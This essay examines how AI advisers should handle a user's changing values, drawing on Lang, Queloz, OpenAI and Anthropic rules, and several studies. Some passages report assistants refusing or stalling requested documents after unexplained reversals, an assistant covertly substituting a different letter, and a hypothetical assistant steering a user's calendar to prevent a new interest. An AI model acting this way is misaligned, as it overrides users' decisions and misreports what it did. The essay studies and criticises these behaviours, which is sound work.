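Lang's adviser would begin by asking the user about her beliefs, values and history. Because people can be wrong about themselves and behaviour is easy to misread, it might combine her answers with her online activity or data from a fitness tracker. It would then build two models, a "digital duplicate" of the user as she is and a model of her "aspirational self", the person she wishes to be. It would give the advice it predicts will best narrow the gap between the two, and it could revise both models.

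The aspirational model also has to include how the user wants to reach her goal. Someone who hopes to lose twenty pounds by Christmas through diet doesn't want to lose them in a month by any means available. If the adviser pushes her too hard, it has misunderstood what she aspires to.

Lang's main example is a lapsed vegetarian, whom we can call Ruth. Ruth has told her adviser that she wants to give up meat again. While staying with a generous host who has cooked a meat dish, she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. She is denying that the aim is hers rather than asking for an exception to it, and Lang thinks there are three possible explanations.

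| Explanation | What Ruth might say | Evidence for it | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | "I never cared about that" | The adviser had little good data about her, or she can show where it went wrong | Concede and correct the model |
| Ruth has changed | "I no longer care about that" | She feels estranged from the old aim and can say what changed | Revise the model |
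| Ruth is making excuses, or doesn't know her own mind | Either of the above | She feels torn, or feels she has betrayed her principles | Question the denial and keep the aim for now |

A person's words are weak evidence of whether she has changed her mind or lapsed. Someone who has drifted away from vegetarianism over several years may sincerely say that she never cared much about it. Her feelings are better evidence, but they can mislead too. People who leave a strict religion may feel guilty for years about things they no longer think wrong. An assistant can also destroy this evidence, as Alice's did by soothing away her guilt.

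The hardest denials to interpret are complaints that an aim asks too much. Lang takes an example from Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu in which a man who thinks he is a utilitarian finds the advice to give his money away so demanding that he adopts a milder view. He may have learned something about utilitarianism, or found out that he was never really a utilitarian. He is making excuses only if he still believes, on reflection, that he ought to give the money away, and calls the theory too demanding so that he doesn't have to. Lang thinks advisers should be suspicious of this complaint because living up to one's values often feels intolerable at the time. That is a fair warning about what people say in the moment, but Dewey would add that what an aim makes people give up is one of the main things they learn by living with it. If Ruth still says a month later that vegetarianism cuts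 her off from people who cook for her, she has given a reason for changing her mind.

### What counts as a lapse

Lang thinks some conflicts can't involve a lapse. He relies on Callard's account of akrasia, which separates two kinds of conflict. A traveller with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but her love of mountains doesn't count against her love of Beethoven. Ruth's two outlooks, however, oppose each other directly. When she thinks as a vegetarian, the taste of the stew is no reason to eat it, but at the table it seems a very good one. Lang compares this to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit but not as both at once. More deliberation won't settle Ruth's conflict, because each outlook leaves out the other's reasons. On this account, a person lapses when she endorses one outlook and acts on the other.

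Under this test, Nadia would not count as having lapsed, because she can value both the restaurant and the lessons without contradiction. They compete only for her time and money. But if she believes she ought to phone a supplier and plans a lesson instead because it is easier, that looks like a lapse.

Philosophers also disagree about what a lapse is. Tenenbaum, in a chapter of *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, notes that they no longer widely agree that weakness of will means acting against one's best judgement. Richard Holton, for example, argued in 1999 that it means giving up a resolution too readily. On Holton's account, Ruth could sincerely change her mind over the stew and still be weak-willed, because she had resolved not to reconsider when somebody offered her meat. An adviser that followed Holton would have to ask whether she had good reason to reopen the question, not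 just whether she was sincere.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. When he meets men hunting for runaway slaves, he leads them to think that the man on his raft is his father, who has smallpox, and afterwards he feels guilty. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia. *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona* (Llobera, 2017) reports that they use the term for cases where acting against one's best judgement turns out better than following it.

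Suppose Huck had Lang's adviser. It would model his aspirational self as an honest boy who returns other people's property. His lie would be sudden, he couldn't justify it, and he would feel that he had betrayed his principles, so he would show the clearest signs of a lapse. Lang therefore accepts that such signs are fallible. He thinks the adviser should by default support the outlook the user endorses on reflection, but allow that the other outlook may be the beginning of a value she hasn't yet grasped.

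Arpaly makes the stronger claim, quoted with approval in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), that following one's best judgement can be seriously irrational when going against it would be only trivially so. One of her examples is Emily, who has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily becomes restless and unhappy in the programme and finally leaves, thinking she is being irrational. In fact she is responding to good evidence that the life doesn't suit her, though she can't yet see it as evidence. Nadia might similarly call herself lazy for skipping supplier calls when she has noticed that she would hate running a restaurant.

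A lapse doesn't necessarily show what a person really values. If a man cheats on his wife, that doesn't show he never cared about being faithful. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the values their conduct expresses should stop talking about real selves altogether.

Readers side with Huck because they already know that slavery is wrong. An adviser confined to Huck's own stated values wouldn't know that, but it would have some other evidence. A lapse usually brings the person something she wants at the time, as Ruth's would bring her dinner, whereas Huck took a risk for Jim. If he kept protecting Jim over several weeks, whatever his mood and even when it made things harder for him, the adviser would have reason to think that he was acquiring a value. But the men were already at the raft, so Huck had to decide before the adviser could gather that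 evidence.

### Co-reasoning

Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to work out together what has happened, which he calls co-reasoning. The adviser contributes its records and its ability to find patterns in them. The user contributes what she feels and what has been going on in her life, most of which the adviser can't observe. Each has to give reasons. If the adviser doubts Ruth, it must say why, and its explanation must match how it reached the doubt. (Lang admits that this is hard for language models, whose explanations can differ from the process that produced the answer.)

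The adviser might ask Ruth whether she used to think eating meat was wrong, what she felt when it reminded her of her aim, and whether other aims had once seemed too demanding and then become manageable. It expects her values to stay the same unless something has changed them, so an abrupt, important and unexplained change needs more evidence than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser has no veto, so Ruth can eat the stew whatever it thinks. But it can decline to revise its models until she has supported her claim, and it should leave them unchanged while the evidence is unclear.

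*Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* similarly argues that current recommender systems endanger autonomy because they bypass the skills people use to form preferences deliberately. It also argues that even asking users what they like isn't enough to solve this.

All three of Lang's explanations seem to assume that Ruth's values are already settled. Matthieu Queloz had challenged a related assumption before replying to Lang directly. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, he argues that in geography, what one person should believe is what anyone should believe, but decisions about how to live leave much more room for the individual. He objects that a personalised adviser tries to predict what its user has to decide. Lang answers that this objection counts only against advisers that tell people what their aspirations are. In co-reasoning the user still decides, and she can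 do so during the conversation. That answer is good, but it means that an adviser should sometimes stop trying to tell a lapse from a change of mind, because if Ruth is making up her mind at the table, she is neither lapsing nor reporting a change that has already happened.

The burden of proof is the weakest part of the proposal because it falls most heavily on people who can't yet explain themselves, including Huck, Emily and anyone in the early stages of what Callard calls aspiration. Lang wants co-reasoning to help aspirants, and the rule against hasty updates keeps the adviser from declaring a new value false. But the rule also leaves the old value in place, so the adviser keeps working towards it.

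### Does the user owe her assistant a reason?

Lang says that a user has to justify only the claim that her values are new, not the values themselves. Ruth needn't prove that eating meat is permissible, but she should be able to give the adviser a reason to believe she has stopped caring. He concedes that explaining why she dropped the old view may turn into a defence of the new one.

If a user asked an adviser to hold her to her aims, she can hardly complain when it asks what changed. But she has no obligation to the adviser and can withdraw the request. If she says "I've thought about it and I don't want to discuss it", the adviser learns little about what changed, but it should still end the conversation. Lang argues that nobody can coherently personalise an assistant to disregard her own perspective from then on, and he compares this limit to John Stuart Mill's argument against voluntary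 slavery.

An adviser that only talks will give some unwelcome reminders if it refuses to update its view of what the user wants, but an assistant that writes letters and pays deposits can also act on that outdated view. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six language models after ten rounds of conversation with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. In two of the three versions, the conversation had favoured keeping Alex out, and the executive then asked for an email offering the job back. In the third, it had favoured bringing Alex back, and the executive then asked for an announcement ruling that out. The executive never gave a reason for the reversal.

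The models withheld the document in 73 of 270 trials. GPT-5.5 always wrote it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 trials and usually asked the user to explain or reconsider first. The five models that Yang tested without the earlier conversation wrote the document every time. Claude did roughly what Lang's rules recommend for an abrupt, unexplained change, but it held up the user's email in the meantime. A model can have doubts and still write the document. When the executive asked GPT-5.5 for its opinion afterwards, it gave a view based on their history in all 45 trials.

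Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people and a scripted assistant. In an invented scenario, each participant backed a start-up, wrote to other investors in support of it, withdrew the money when the lead investor pulled out, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment |
|---|---|---|
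| Wrote the letter | 88% | 0% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 61% | 0% |
| Challenged the decision (three versions) | 47–60% | 0% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 12% | 75% |

Even an offer of advice cut the share of people who went through with the decision by more than 25 percentage points. "No veto" therefore protects users less than it seems to, although they could have got the letter at once by repeating the request. Having to ask again may have caused some of the drop. People were also unsure of their decisions. Among those whose assistant simply complied, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, so some who hesitated may have been glad of the pause.

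The substituted letter is much harder to defend. People thought this assistant had questioned them no more than the compliant one had, and 11 of the 45 who sent its letter said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. Lang's rules forbid the substitution because the assistant gave no reasons, so the user had nothing to respond to.

An assistant that refuses to update its picture of the user begins to control her when it acts on that picture against her present instruction. It can keep a disputed entry in its records and still write the letter she asks for. The main exception is a refusal she has authorised. In one report Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn a system's design had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The case would look different if the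 programmer had said that the learning was finished and the assistant had still refused.

### Bad values, undue influence and isolation

An adviser that helps people live by their own values may help some of them become worse. Lang imagines a eugenicist who sincerely believes in forced sterilisation. One could accept this risk, as people do with other technologies, or exclude values far outside present moral debate, though an adviser could still encourage an influencer's vanity under that rule. Lang prefers to reply that people tend to abandon bad values when they examine them closely, and that they give up a value more decisively after trying it and being disappointed.

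He offers no evidence for this, and co-reasoning could have the opposite effect. If the eugenicist felt pity for a patient, an adviser that stressed consistency might treat the pity as a lapse. It might have pressed Huck to hand Jim over for the same reason. Excluding extreme values would not have protected Jim either, because supporting slavery wasn't considered extreme in Huck's Missouri. An adviser needs some moral limits that don't depend on its user or on local opinion, and Lang's design doesn't provide them.

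The interference objection is that the adviser may create the values it claims to find. A user who thinks it knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and grow into it. Lang replies that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and that advertisers, campaigns and families already influence people without their agreement. He would let users choose how forceful the adviser is, with a cautious default that keeps to text and plainly stated facts. The default is sensible, but the comparison with advertisers is weaker. Lang counts it in the adviser's favour that its influence comes from the user's own commitments, and when Ruth disputes the model, she is disputing whether those commitments are hers. Letting users choose also gives the least protection to lonely or impressionable users, who may be the most likely to want a forceful adviser.

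Lang has a better answer to the charge of solipsism, that such an adviser would leave people alone with their own opinions. A man who wants to be a more loving father will presumably get advice that sends him back to his family, and they will change his views in ways the adviser can't. If someone aspires to complete self-reliance and becomes isolated, Lang blames the aspiration. But the father might also bring the adviser a worry he would once have brought to his wife. She could tell him that his whole idea of a good father is wrong, while the adviser only works out what follows from that idea.

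### Queloz's political critique

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz objects that Lang plans for confused users but not for powerful companies and governments. He draws on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which holds that preventing the worst abuses of power comes before achieving the greatest good. For Queloz, the worst outcome is someone using a trusted adviser to manipulate the people who depend on it.

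Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his design would prevent this if its makers followed it. Once paired with a user, the adviser would have a "single intake valve" and learn only from her. Outsiders could influence it only through the basic theories it needs to work, such as its account of how values change, and its makers could disclose those. He grants that making companies comply, and checking that they have, is a separate and difficult problem. This concedes most of Queloz's point, because a company chooses the underlying model and its training before any user arrives and would normally be able to replace them later. Since Lang set out to guide the design of real products, he needs to address compliance himself.

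Queloz also thinks that co-reasoning is unequal. In an argument about what Ruth values, the adviser can tell her that she felt differently on "132 prior occasions" and that today is an outlier. Lang agrees that Ruth would find this hard to resist, but thinks it should be hard to resist, since she ought to take the same evidence seriously if it came from thirty friends or her own journal.

But like Mark's approval of the cult, this record is weak evidence, because it would be about as likely whether Ruth had changed her mind or lapsed. If she changed her mind last week, she would still have felt like a vegetarian on all 132 earlier occasions, just as she would if she were lapsing now. Queloz is right that an impressive number could persuade people when it shouldn't. Long stability does suggest that she rarely changes her mind, but if she never disowned the aim on those occasions, it also suggests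 that she rarely makes excuses of this kind. A record of ten earlier denials, nine of which she took back within a week, would be much better evidence of a lapse. Friends who had seen her since last week could also help, because they might have noticed a change that the adviser couldn't.

His remaining objection is that personal advice can hide injustice by treating it as a problem of self-improvement. Suppose Nadia first thought of leaving the pharmacy because its owners had cut the staff by half. Her assistant helps her plan a restaurant, manage her stress and sleep better, and she never considers that her colleagues are exhausted for the same reason and that they could complain together. Lang replies that this depends on the user, since someone with political aims would get help with those, and that nothing in personalisation makes people treat politics as private.

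That answer works for a user who already sees her trouble as political. Nadia doesn't, and an adviser that starts from her aspirations may never bring it up. Queloz proposes three constraints: preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms built into advisers, and some civic burdens should not be open to personalisation. Lang accepts the first two, though he has doubts about how far democratic control should go. He rejects the third because an adviser that pushed Shklar's politics on its users would no longer be personalised. He is right that it shouldn't recruit Nadia to a cause, but it could still tell her that staffing cuts are a common reason for pharmacists to leave, if that is true, and ask whether her colleagues feel the same.

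## What an assistant that supports evolving ends does differently

Nadia's assistant spends most of the year on practical jobs rather than advice, such as working out what dishes cost, reading leases, booking visits and moving money. Its designer has to decide how it should do these jobs while her goal may be changing. A fair comparison needs a good goal-satisfaction assistant, one that is unsure what she wants, asks when the answer matters and allows that her wants may have changed. The alternative, called "provisional design" here, treats the restaurant as an end-in-view, a goal Nadia may revise if the work gives her reason to.

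### Nadia's year under each design

| Step | Goal-satisfaction design | Provisional design | Would better goal inference lead to the same act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the request | Asks what she means by a restaurant, and agrees a budget and a deadline | Also asks what she hopes the restaurant will give her, and agrees a date for looking at the goal again | Yes |
| Spring: progress reports | Reports savings, sites and menu costs | Also reports what the work shows about life as an owner | Yes, if it aims at informed preferences |
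| Spring: dividing the work | Takes over whatever it can do better or faster | Leaves her some of the work that could change what she wants | Not always |
| All year: memory | Keeps whatever improves its predictions, and gives recent evidence more weight | Keeps the goal with its date and her reason, and lets old evidence expire | Only in part |
| June: her interest shifts | Asks whether the goal has changed and serves her answer | Also offers a way to find out, in case she doesn't know | Mostly |
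| June: the deposit | Pays if she probably still wants the restaurant, and otherwise checks | Looks for a way to delay or soften the commitment until she has tried paid teaching | Often |

In January both assistants ask much the same questions, because to choose sites well, a goal-satisfaction assistant also has to know whether Nadia cares more about independence or the craft of cooking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, gives a similar example in which a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant confirms the dates and area and proposes a limit of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. The rules require every such agreement to have a timer, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new agreement. OpenAI intends this to limit what the assistant does on its own, but a three-month timer would also give Nadia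 a regular chance to say that the restaurant no longer appealed to her.

By April the assistant has worked out what the menu will cost and has information about the goal that Nadia doesn't. Suppose it has found that the owner of a twelve-seat restaurant would spend about 15 hours of a 60-hour week cooking. A report on savings and sites could leave this out, because it doesn't change the plan. The provisional assistant would include it because it bears on whether she wants the result, and so would a goal-satisfaction assistant that serves informed preferences. The two would differ only if the assistant's training rewarded finished projects, which would give it a reason to leave out discouraging facts.

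The designs differ more clearly in how they divide the work. A goal-satisfaction assistant might test the menu through a caterer and a survey, while the provisional assistant leaves the Saturdays to Nadia because that is where her tastes are forming. She also needs to do some of the less pleasant work. If the assistant handles every supplier, rota and extractor fan, she will find out whether she likes cooking for people but not whether she would like owning a restaurant. A reasonable rule is to leave her a sample of whatever she would do every week if the plan succeeded, including the dull parts, and to take over the rest. She can refuse even that sample, and may have to if the pharmacy leaves her no free evenings.

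Both assistants need to date what they store. An assistant that allows for a change in the user's goals notices one far sooner than an assistant that rules it out, so good inference already gives more weight to recent evidence. A perfect reasoner would have no reason to delete the older evidence, because it never expects to do worse by knowing more. But Nadia isn't a perfect reasoner, and five months of her own enthusiastic messages about restaurants can persuade her against a new interest, even if they show little about what she wants now. The provisional assistant might therefore keep her goal and her reason for it until the next review, and keep leases and accounts for as long as she needs them. It would delete its notes on her moods and tastes after each review unless she chose to save them.

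When her interest shifts, either assistant should tell her what it has noticed. It might write: "You've taught every Saturday this month and missed two calls with suppliers. The deposit is due on Friday. Has anything changed?" That wording allows for a lapse, a new way of finding customers or a new end. The provisional assistant also offers to arrange one class for paying strangers. If she declines and says she still wants the restaurant, both assistants go back to work. An assistant that kept raising the subject would be pushing her towards teaching.

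The deposit gives both assistants reason to hesitate. OpenAI asks its models to limit the irreversible consequences of a misunderstanding when a user's goals or values are unclear, and to prefer steps that are easy to undo. Either assistant might ask the landlord for two more weeks, a refundable deposit or a clause that lets her leave the lease early.

### Where the designs part

An assistant that was better at inferring Nadia's goals would also do most of these things, so the two designs differ less than their descriptions suggest. They behave differently when Nadia could acquire a new end.

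Suppose the assistant estimates a 20% chance that she already prefers teaching, and predicts that taking the paid class would raise the chance that she prefers it to 40% by changing her preference. Signing a lease she doesn't want would leave her 10 units worse off. If the assistant asks for two more weeks, there is a 70% chance that the landlord finds another tenant, which would leave her 6 units worse off if she still wants the restaurant. By the end of the two weeks, she will know whether she prefers teaching or the restaurant.

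| Deposit | Paid class | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on Friday | Goes ahead | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 |
| Ask for two weeks | Goes ahead | 0.6 × 0.7 × 6 = 2.5 |
| Ask for two weeks | Doesn't happen | 0.8 × 0.7 × 6 = 3.4 |
| Pay on Friday | Doesn't happen | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |

If the class is going ahead anyway, waiting is better than paying. But paying on Friday and preventing the class has the smallest expected loss, because Nadia can't regret the lease because of an interest she never develops. An assistant that manages her calendar could prevent the class by booking a supplier visit on the right Saturday, and every prediction behind that decision could be accurate.

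The calculation leaves out whatever Nadia would gain from a life of teaching. To include it, the designer would have to compare that life with her life as a contented restaurant owner, and more accurate inference can't provide that comparison. The designer could instead forbid the assistant to prevent such changes. That would solve the problem, but the rule concerns how Nadia's values may develop, not what they are, so it belongs to the provisional design.

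The caterer's case raises the same difficulty. If Nadia's Saturdays serve only to test the menu, a goal-satisfaction assistant has no reason to keep them unless she says she enjoys them. In February, before any neighbour had asked her a question, she might not have said so. The provisional design can err in the opposite direction, because someone who keeps her weekends free for interests she may never develop will open her restaurant late.

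Success also differs between the designs. If Nadia has her restaurant in December and likes it, the goal-satisfaction assistant has succeeded. Under the provisional design, it also matters whether she had a chance to discover that she wanted something else. An assistant that prevented the class would have failed by that standard, even though Nadia had no complaint. The standard is demanding, and it is much harder to check whether an assistant met it than whether a restaurant exists.

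### What the companies' rules ask for

Under the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, an assistant should apply "big-picture thinking" to a user's long-term goals, but must "never overstep" by pursuing goals that the user's instructions neither state nor logically require. In OpenAI's example, an assistant may advise a user who is having trouble with a peer, but must not message the peer. Nadia's assistant could therefore tell her that teaching looks like a serious option, but it couldn't ask the college about a job on her behalf, even if doing so seemed to be in her best interest.

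A later instruction from Nadia replaces an earlier one. When it is unclear whether a user has moved on, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards treating what they said before as still relevant. Missed phone calls aren't an instruction, so the restaurant would remain Nadia's goal until she said otherwise. This approach is close to a goal-satisfaction design, though the caution about irreversible steps softens it.

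OpenAI wants the assistant to assume that a user cares at least a little about fulfilling her potential, being kind, finding out what is true and seeing humanity flourish, unless it has evidence otherwise. Any instruction, even an implied one, overrides this assumption. The assistant may politely push back on a request that seems to harm the user's interests, but should then respect her decision. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October revision also added a section on real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

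Under the rules, the assistant must not "pursue its own agenda beyond helping the user" or adopt goals such as revenue and upselling. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and a good answer tells her that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is open to interpretation, since a company could call almost any long conversation about a user's values beneficial.

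OpenAI has since revised the rules, adding principles for users under 18 in December 2025. Its update of 18 August 2026 dealt mainly with false premises, honesty about what a model can do, and teenagers' relationships with the assistant. The company's summaries list no change to the rules on long-term goals or autonomy.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. Anthropic says the document explains the values it would like Claude to embody and the reasons for them, and that it is "written primarily for Claude". OpenAI writes its rules mainly for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can debate them. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as respect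 her autonomy.

Both documents seem to lead the assistant to raise the matter before Friday and accept Nadia's decision. Its behaviour could differ between them if she had never shown any wish to discuss her life. An OpenAI model would start from a weak assumption about what she cares about, and her businesslike manner might be enough to override it. Claude would weigh her flourishing in its own right, which gives it more reason to mention the lessons and more scope to misjudge them. To guard against a hidden agenda, OpenAI tries to confine the model's aims to what its instructions entail, while Anthropic gives the model values and depends more on those values being good.

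Published rules are weak evidence of how assistants behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. It also treats memory as a product feature outside those rules, so they don't cover how long Nadia's January goal is stored.

### Tests of support for a user's agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers narrowed these down to 500 varied ones. Another model, o3, graded each answer, starting from ten points and deducting some for each listed fault. In the first test below, for instance, an answer lost four points if its questions missed the most important unknown.

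| Behaviour | What earned a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information the user left out | 24% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Accepting an unusual value and acting on it | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false statement unprompted | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39% |
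| Encouraging learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or adviser | 33% |

To check the grading, the researchers asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers. The grader's scores matched the average human rating more closely than individual raters' scores matched the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). These results are reassuring about the grader, but they also show how much people disagree about what supports someone's agency.

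Newer models asked clarifying questions much more often. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. All of these models are more than a year old, so the averages are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. But the increase shows that developers can change this behaviour quickly.

The score for value manipulation is harder to interpret. To keep the models' safety training from affecting the results, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the imaginary users harmless but odd values, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and made them choose between the odd value and something conventional like money. A model lost points for steering the user towards the conventional option. Anthropic's models had the lowest average of any developer's on this measure, 25%, although they did best across all six behaviours. But a model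 that asks a user whether she would really turn down £5,000 a year to work at a company with a palindromic name may be pushing her towards convention, or helping her test a value she has never had to give anything up for. Each test consisted of one message and one answer, so it couldn't show whether the model would have accepted a "yes" from her.

In the test of important decisions, users asked the model to make a decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. Models typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored 60% on average and xAI's scored 18%. A low score isn't always a failure, because a user can hear a recommendation and the reasons for it and still decide for herself.

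The learning test is more useful for comparing the two designs. The imaginary students had asked for guidance without the answer, but most models explained the method and then gave the answer. These models neither did what the students asked nor helped them learn. At least in this test, an assistant that was better at satisfying users' goals would also have been better at supporting their development.

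The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, has tested a chatbot that asks people to reflect. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment from August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no chatbot, a second could consult one if they wished, and a third had to message one before answering each question. The fourth group also had to message a chatbot before each answer, but theirs had instructions to withhold answers and ask questions such as "What would a successful outcome look like?"

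Participants then faced a series of problems, each in two versions. In one problem, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and learned that a library was offering a better room free. Half had already paid £300 that they couldn't get back, and the rest £30. In another, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes, and either arrived on time or got stuck. The table shows the difference in people's choices between the two versions, in percentage points.

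| What differed between the versions | No chatbot | Chatbot that gave answers | Chatbot that prompted reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much they had already paid | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Whether the better route had gone badly | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Whether the list included a clearly inferior option | 10 | 30 | 17 |
| Whether saving five people meant pulling a lever or pushing a man to his death | 71 | 67 | 56 |

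On the first two problems, the chatbot that gave answers clearly reduced the bias, while the reflective one improved it by an amount small enough to be chance. On the third, the answering chatbot gave muddled advice and the bias got worse. These results suggest that questions are a poor way to correct a plain mistake. If Nadia is holding on to the restaurant because she has already paid an architect £2,000, her assistant should tell her that the money is gone whichever life she chooses.

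The reflective chatbot had its clearest effect on the moral problem. The gap between people's responses to the two cases narrowed, almost entirely because their willingness to approve of pushing the man rose by about 13 points. BIT suggests that reflection made people more consistent, but also points out that followers of Kant have a principled reason to treat the two cases differently. Although the chatbot was instructed not to give answers, it moved people's moral judgements in a particular direction, and whether that was an improvement is open to dispute.

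People were also more likely to drop out if they had to use a chatbot. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without one, compared with 70% with the answering chatbot and 65% with the reflective one. The median time rose from about six minutes to nearly ten with either chatbot, so most of the added dropout and time came from having to use a chatbot at all. Because so many people left, BIT warns that under the worst assumptions some of the effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse. When the researchers took the chatbots away and set two similar problems, they found no significant differences between the groups, so there was no sign that reflecting had become a habit.

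The experiment mostly tested biases and didn't ask participants about their own values. Someone can reason correctly about hotel deposits and taxi routes and still not know whether she wants to teach.

### Value-stewardship agents

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "value-stewardship agents", assistants that would deal with values directly. They are meant to avoid two faults. An assistant that serves whatever a user expresses will reinforce impulses she later rejects, and one that looks for her "true" values without constraints may read its own interpretation into her behaviour. The paper argues that asking more questions won't solve this on its own, because an assistant can't recognise an adequate answer without an account of what a value is.

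Its main suggestion is to describe a value by what a person attends to when she makes a meaningful choice. If a user says she wants to live healthily, for example, the assistant would find out whether she cares about enjoying exercise or improving her test results. On a good Saturday, Nadia might attend to whether a nervous pupil tries the sauce again after burning it. That description would be more useful than "prefers teaching" because it could also guide her when training a young cook in a restaurant.

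Researchers have built part of this in a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should answer difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who began by quoting the Bible might end by saying that the girl should have a chance to talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

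These interviews produce guidance for a chatbot that serves many people. A value-stewardship agent would instead have to follow one person through a long project, notice when her values were changing, and act on them without eroding them. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls its general approach "still mostly theoretical". It also leaves open whether values recorded this way would lead an agent to act as the user wants.

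Dewey's account points to a further problem with the method, which filters out anything a person cares about only as a means to something else. In March, Nadia's lessons were only a means, since she was cooking on Saturdays to test a menu. An agent using the method would have discarded the lessons just as a new end was about to develop from them. It could avoid this by keeping such means on record for a while and asking about them again at the next review.

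### Costs of the approach

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Sturgeon and colleagues note that experienced users may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer the assistant's best guess to a question. In larger decisions, waiting can mean losing an opportunity for good, as Nadia might lose the site if she takes two extra weeks.

Questions also become less useful with repetition. OpenAI warns that an assistant that asks for confirmation of trivial steps may train its users to approve everything automatically. If Nadia's assistant asked every week what the restaurant meant to her, she would probably be giving stock answers by March and have nothing fresh to say in June, when the question mattered. Questions can also do harm even when she is free to ignore them. In Yang's experiment with start-up investors, the mere offer of an opinion made people much less likely to go through with their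 decision. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" often enough could lead her to give up on a good restaurant.

Many people will also find the coaching unwelcome. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. An answer that begins by questioning the ethics of the business would break OpenAI's rules. For similar reasons, it would be irritating if the assistant began its answer to Nadia's first request by questioning whether she really wanted a restaurant. She asked for help with a plan, and the assistant had no evidence yet that anything was wrong with it.

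Privacy is a more serious problem, because the provisional design needs more intimate information. An assistant can track a savings goal using Nadia's bank balance, but to notice that her interest is shifting and ask a sensible question about it, it needs to know what bores and excites her over months. If a landlord or a company selling cookery courses got hold of those notes, they would know when she was wavering. Deleting the notes after each review would reduce the risk but make the assistant worse at noticing slow changes. Nadia should make that trade-off herself, which she can do only if the assistant shows her what it has inferred as well as what she told it.

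The company's incentives make all of this worse. A user who keeps reconsidering her life has more conversations, reveals more about herself and becomes a customer for new things. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests having an intermediary bargain for thousands of users and pay the AI company according to how much those users benefit by their own standards. This would remove the reward for wasting people's time, but someone would have to measure the benefit. If they measured users' satisfaction with their lives, the company would gain by making users easier to satisfy, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues found with rewarding later approval.

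### When to do as asked

For most requests, discussing the user's ends does not do enough good to justify these drawbacks. Someone who wants a train ticket, a corrected spreadsheet or a polite email to a landlord should get it without a conversation about her ends. The same goes for anything she can easily undo, since she will learn more from trying it than from discussing it.

Discussing a user's ends with her makes sense when a decision is hard to reverse and there is some sign that she is changing or hasn't tried what she is about to choose. There also has to be enough time for a conversation or a trial to help. A user leaving a violent partner tonight is making an enormous decision, but she needs a safe place to stay, not an invitation to reflect. Someone who has thought about emigrating for ten years and spent two long summers in the country probably needs help with the visa.

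The user can also end the discussion. If Nadia has said she doesn't want to discuss whether to open a restaurant, the assistant should still tell her about an important new fact, such as the state of the drains, but it shouldn't use the drains as an excuse to ask about teaching. If she has asked it to hold her to the plan through dull weeks, it should remind her of the plan when she skips a call.

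The deposit justifies one conversation. The assistant should tell Nadia how the lease would affect her Saturdays, mention the paid class, and offer to ask the landlord for more time. If she hears this and still tells it to pay, it should pay before Friday and wait until the date they agreed on to review the goal again.
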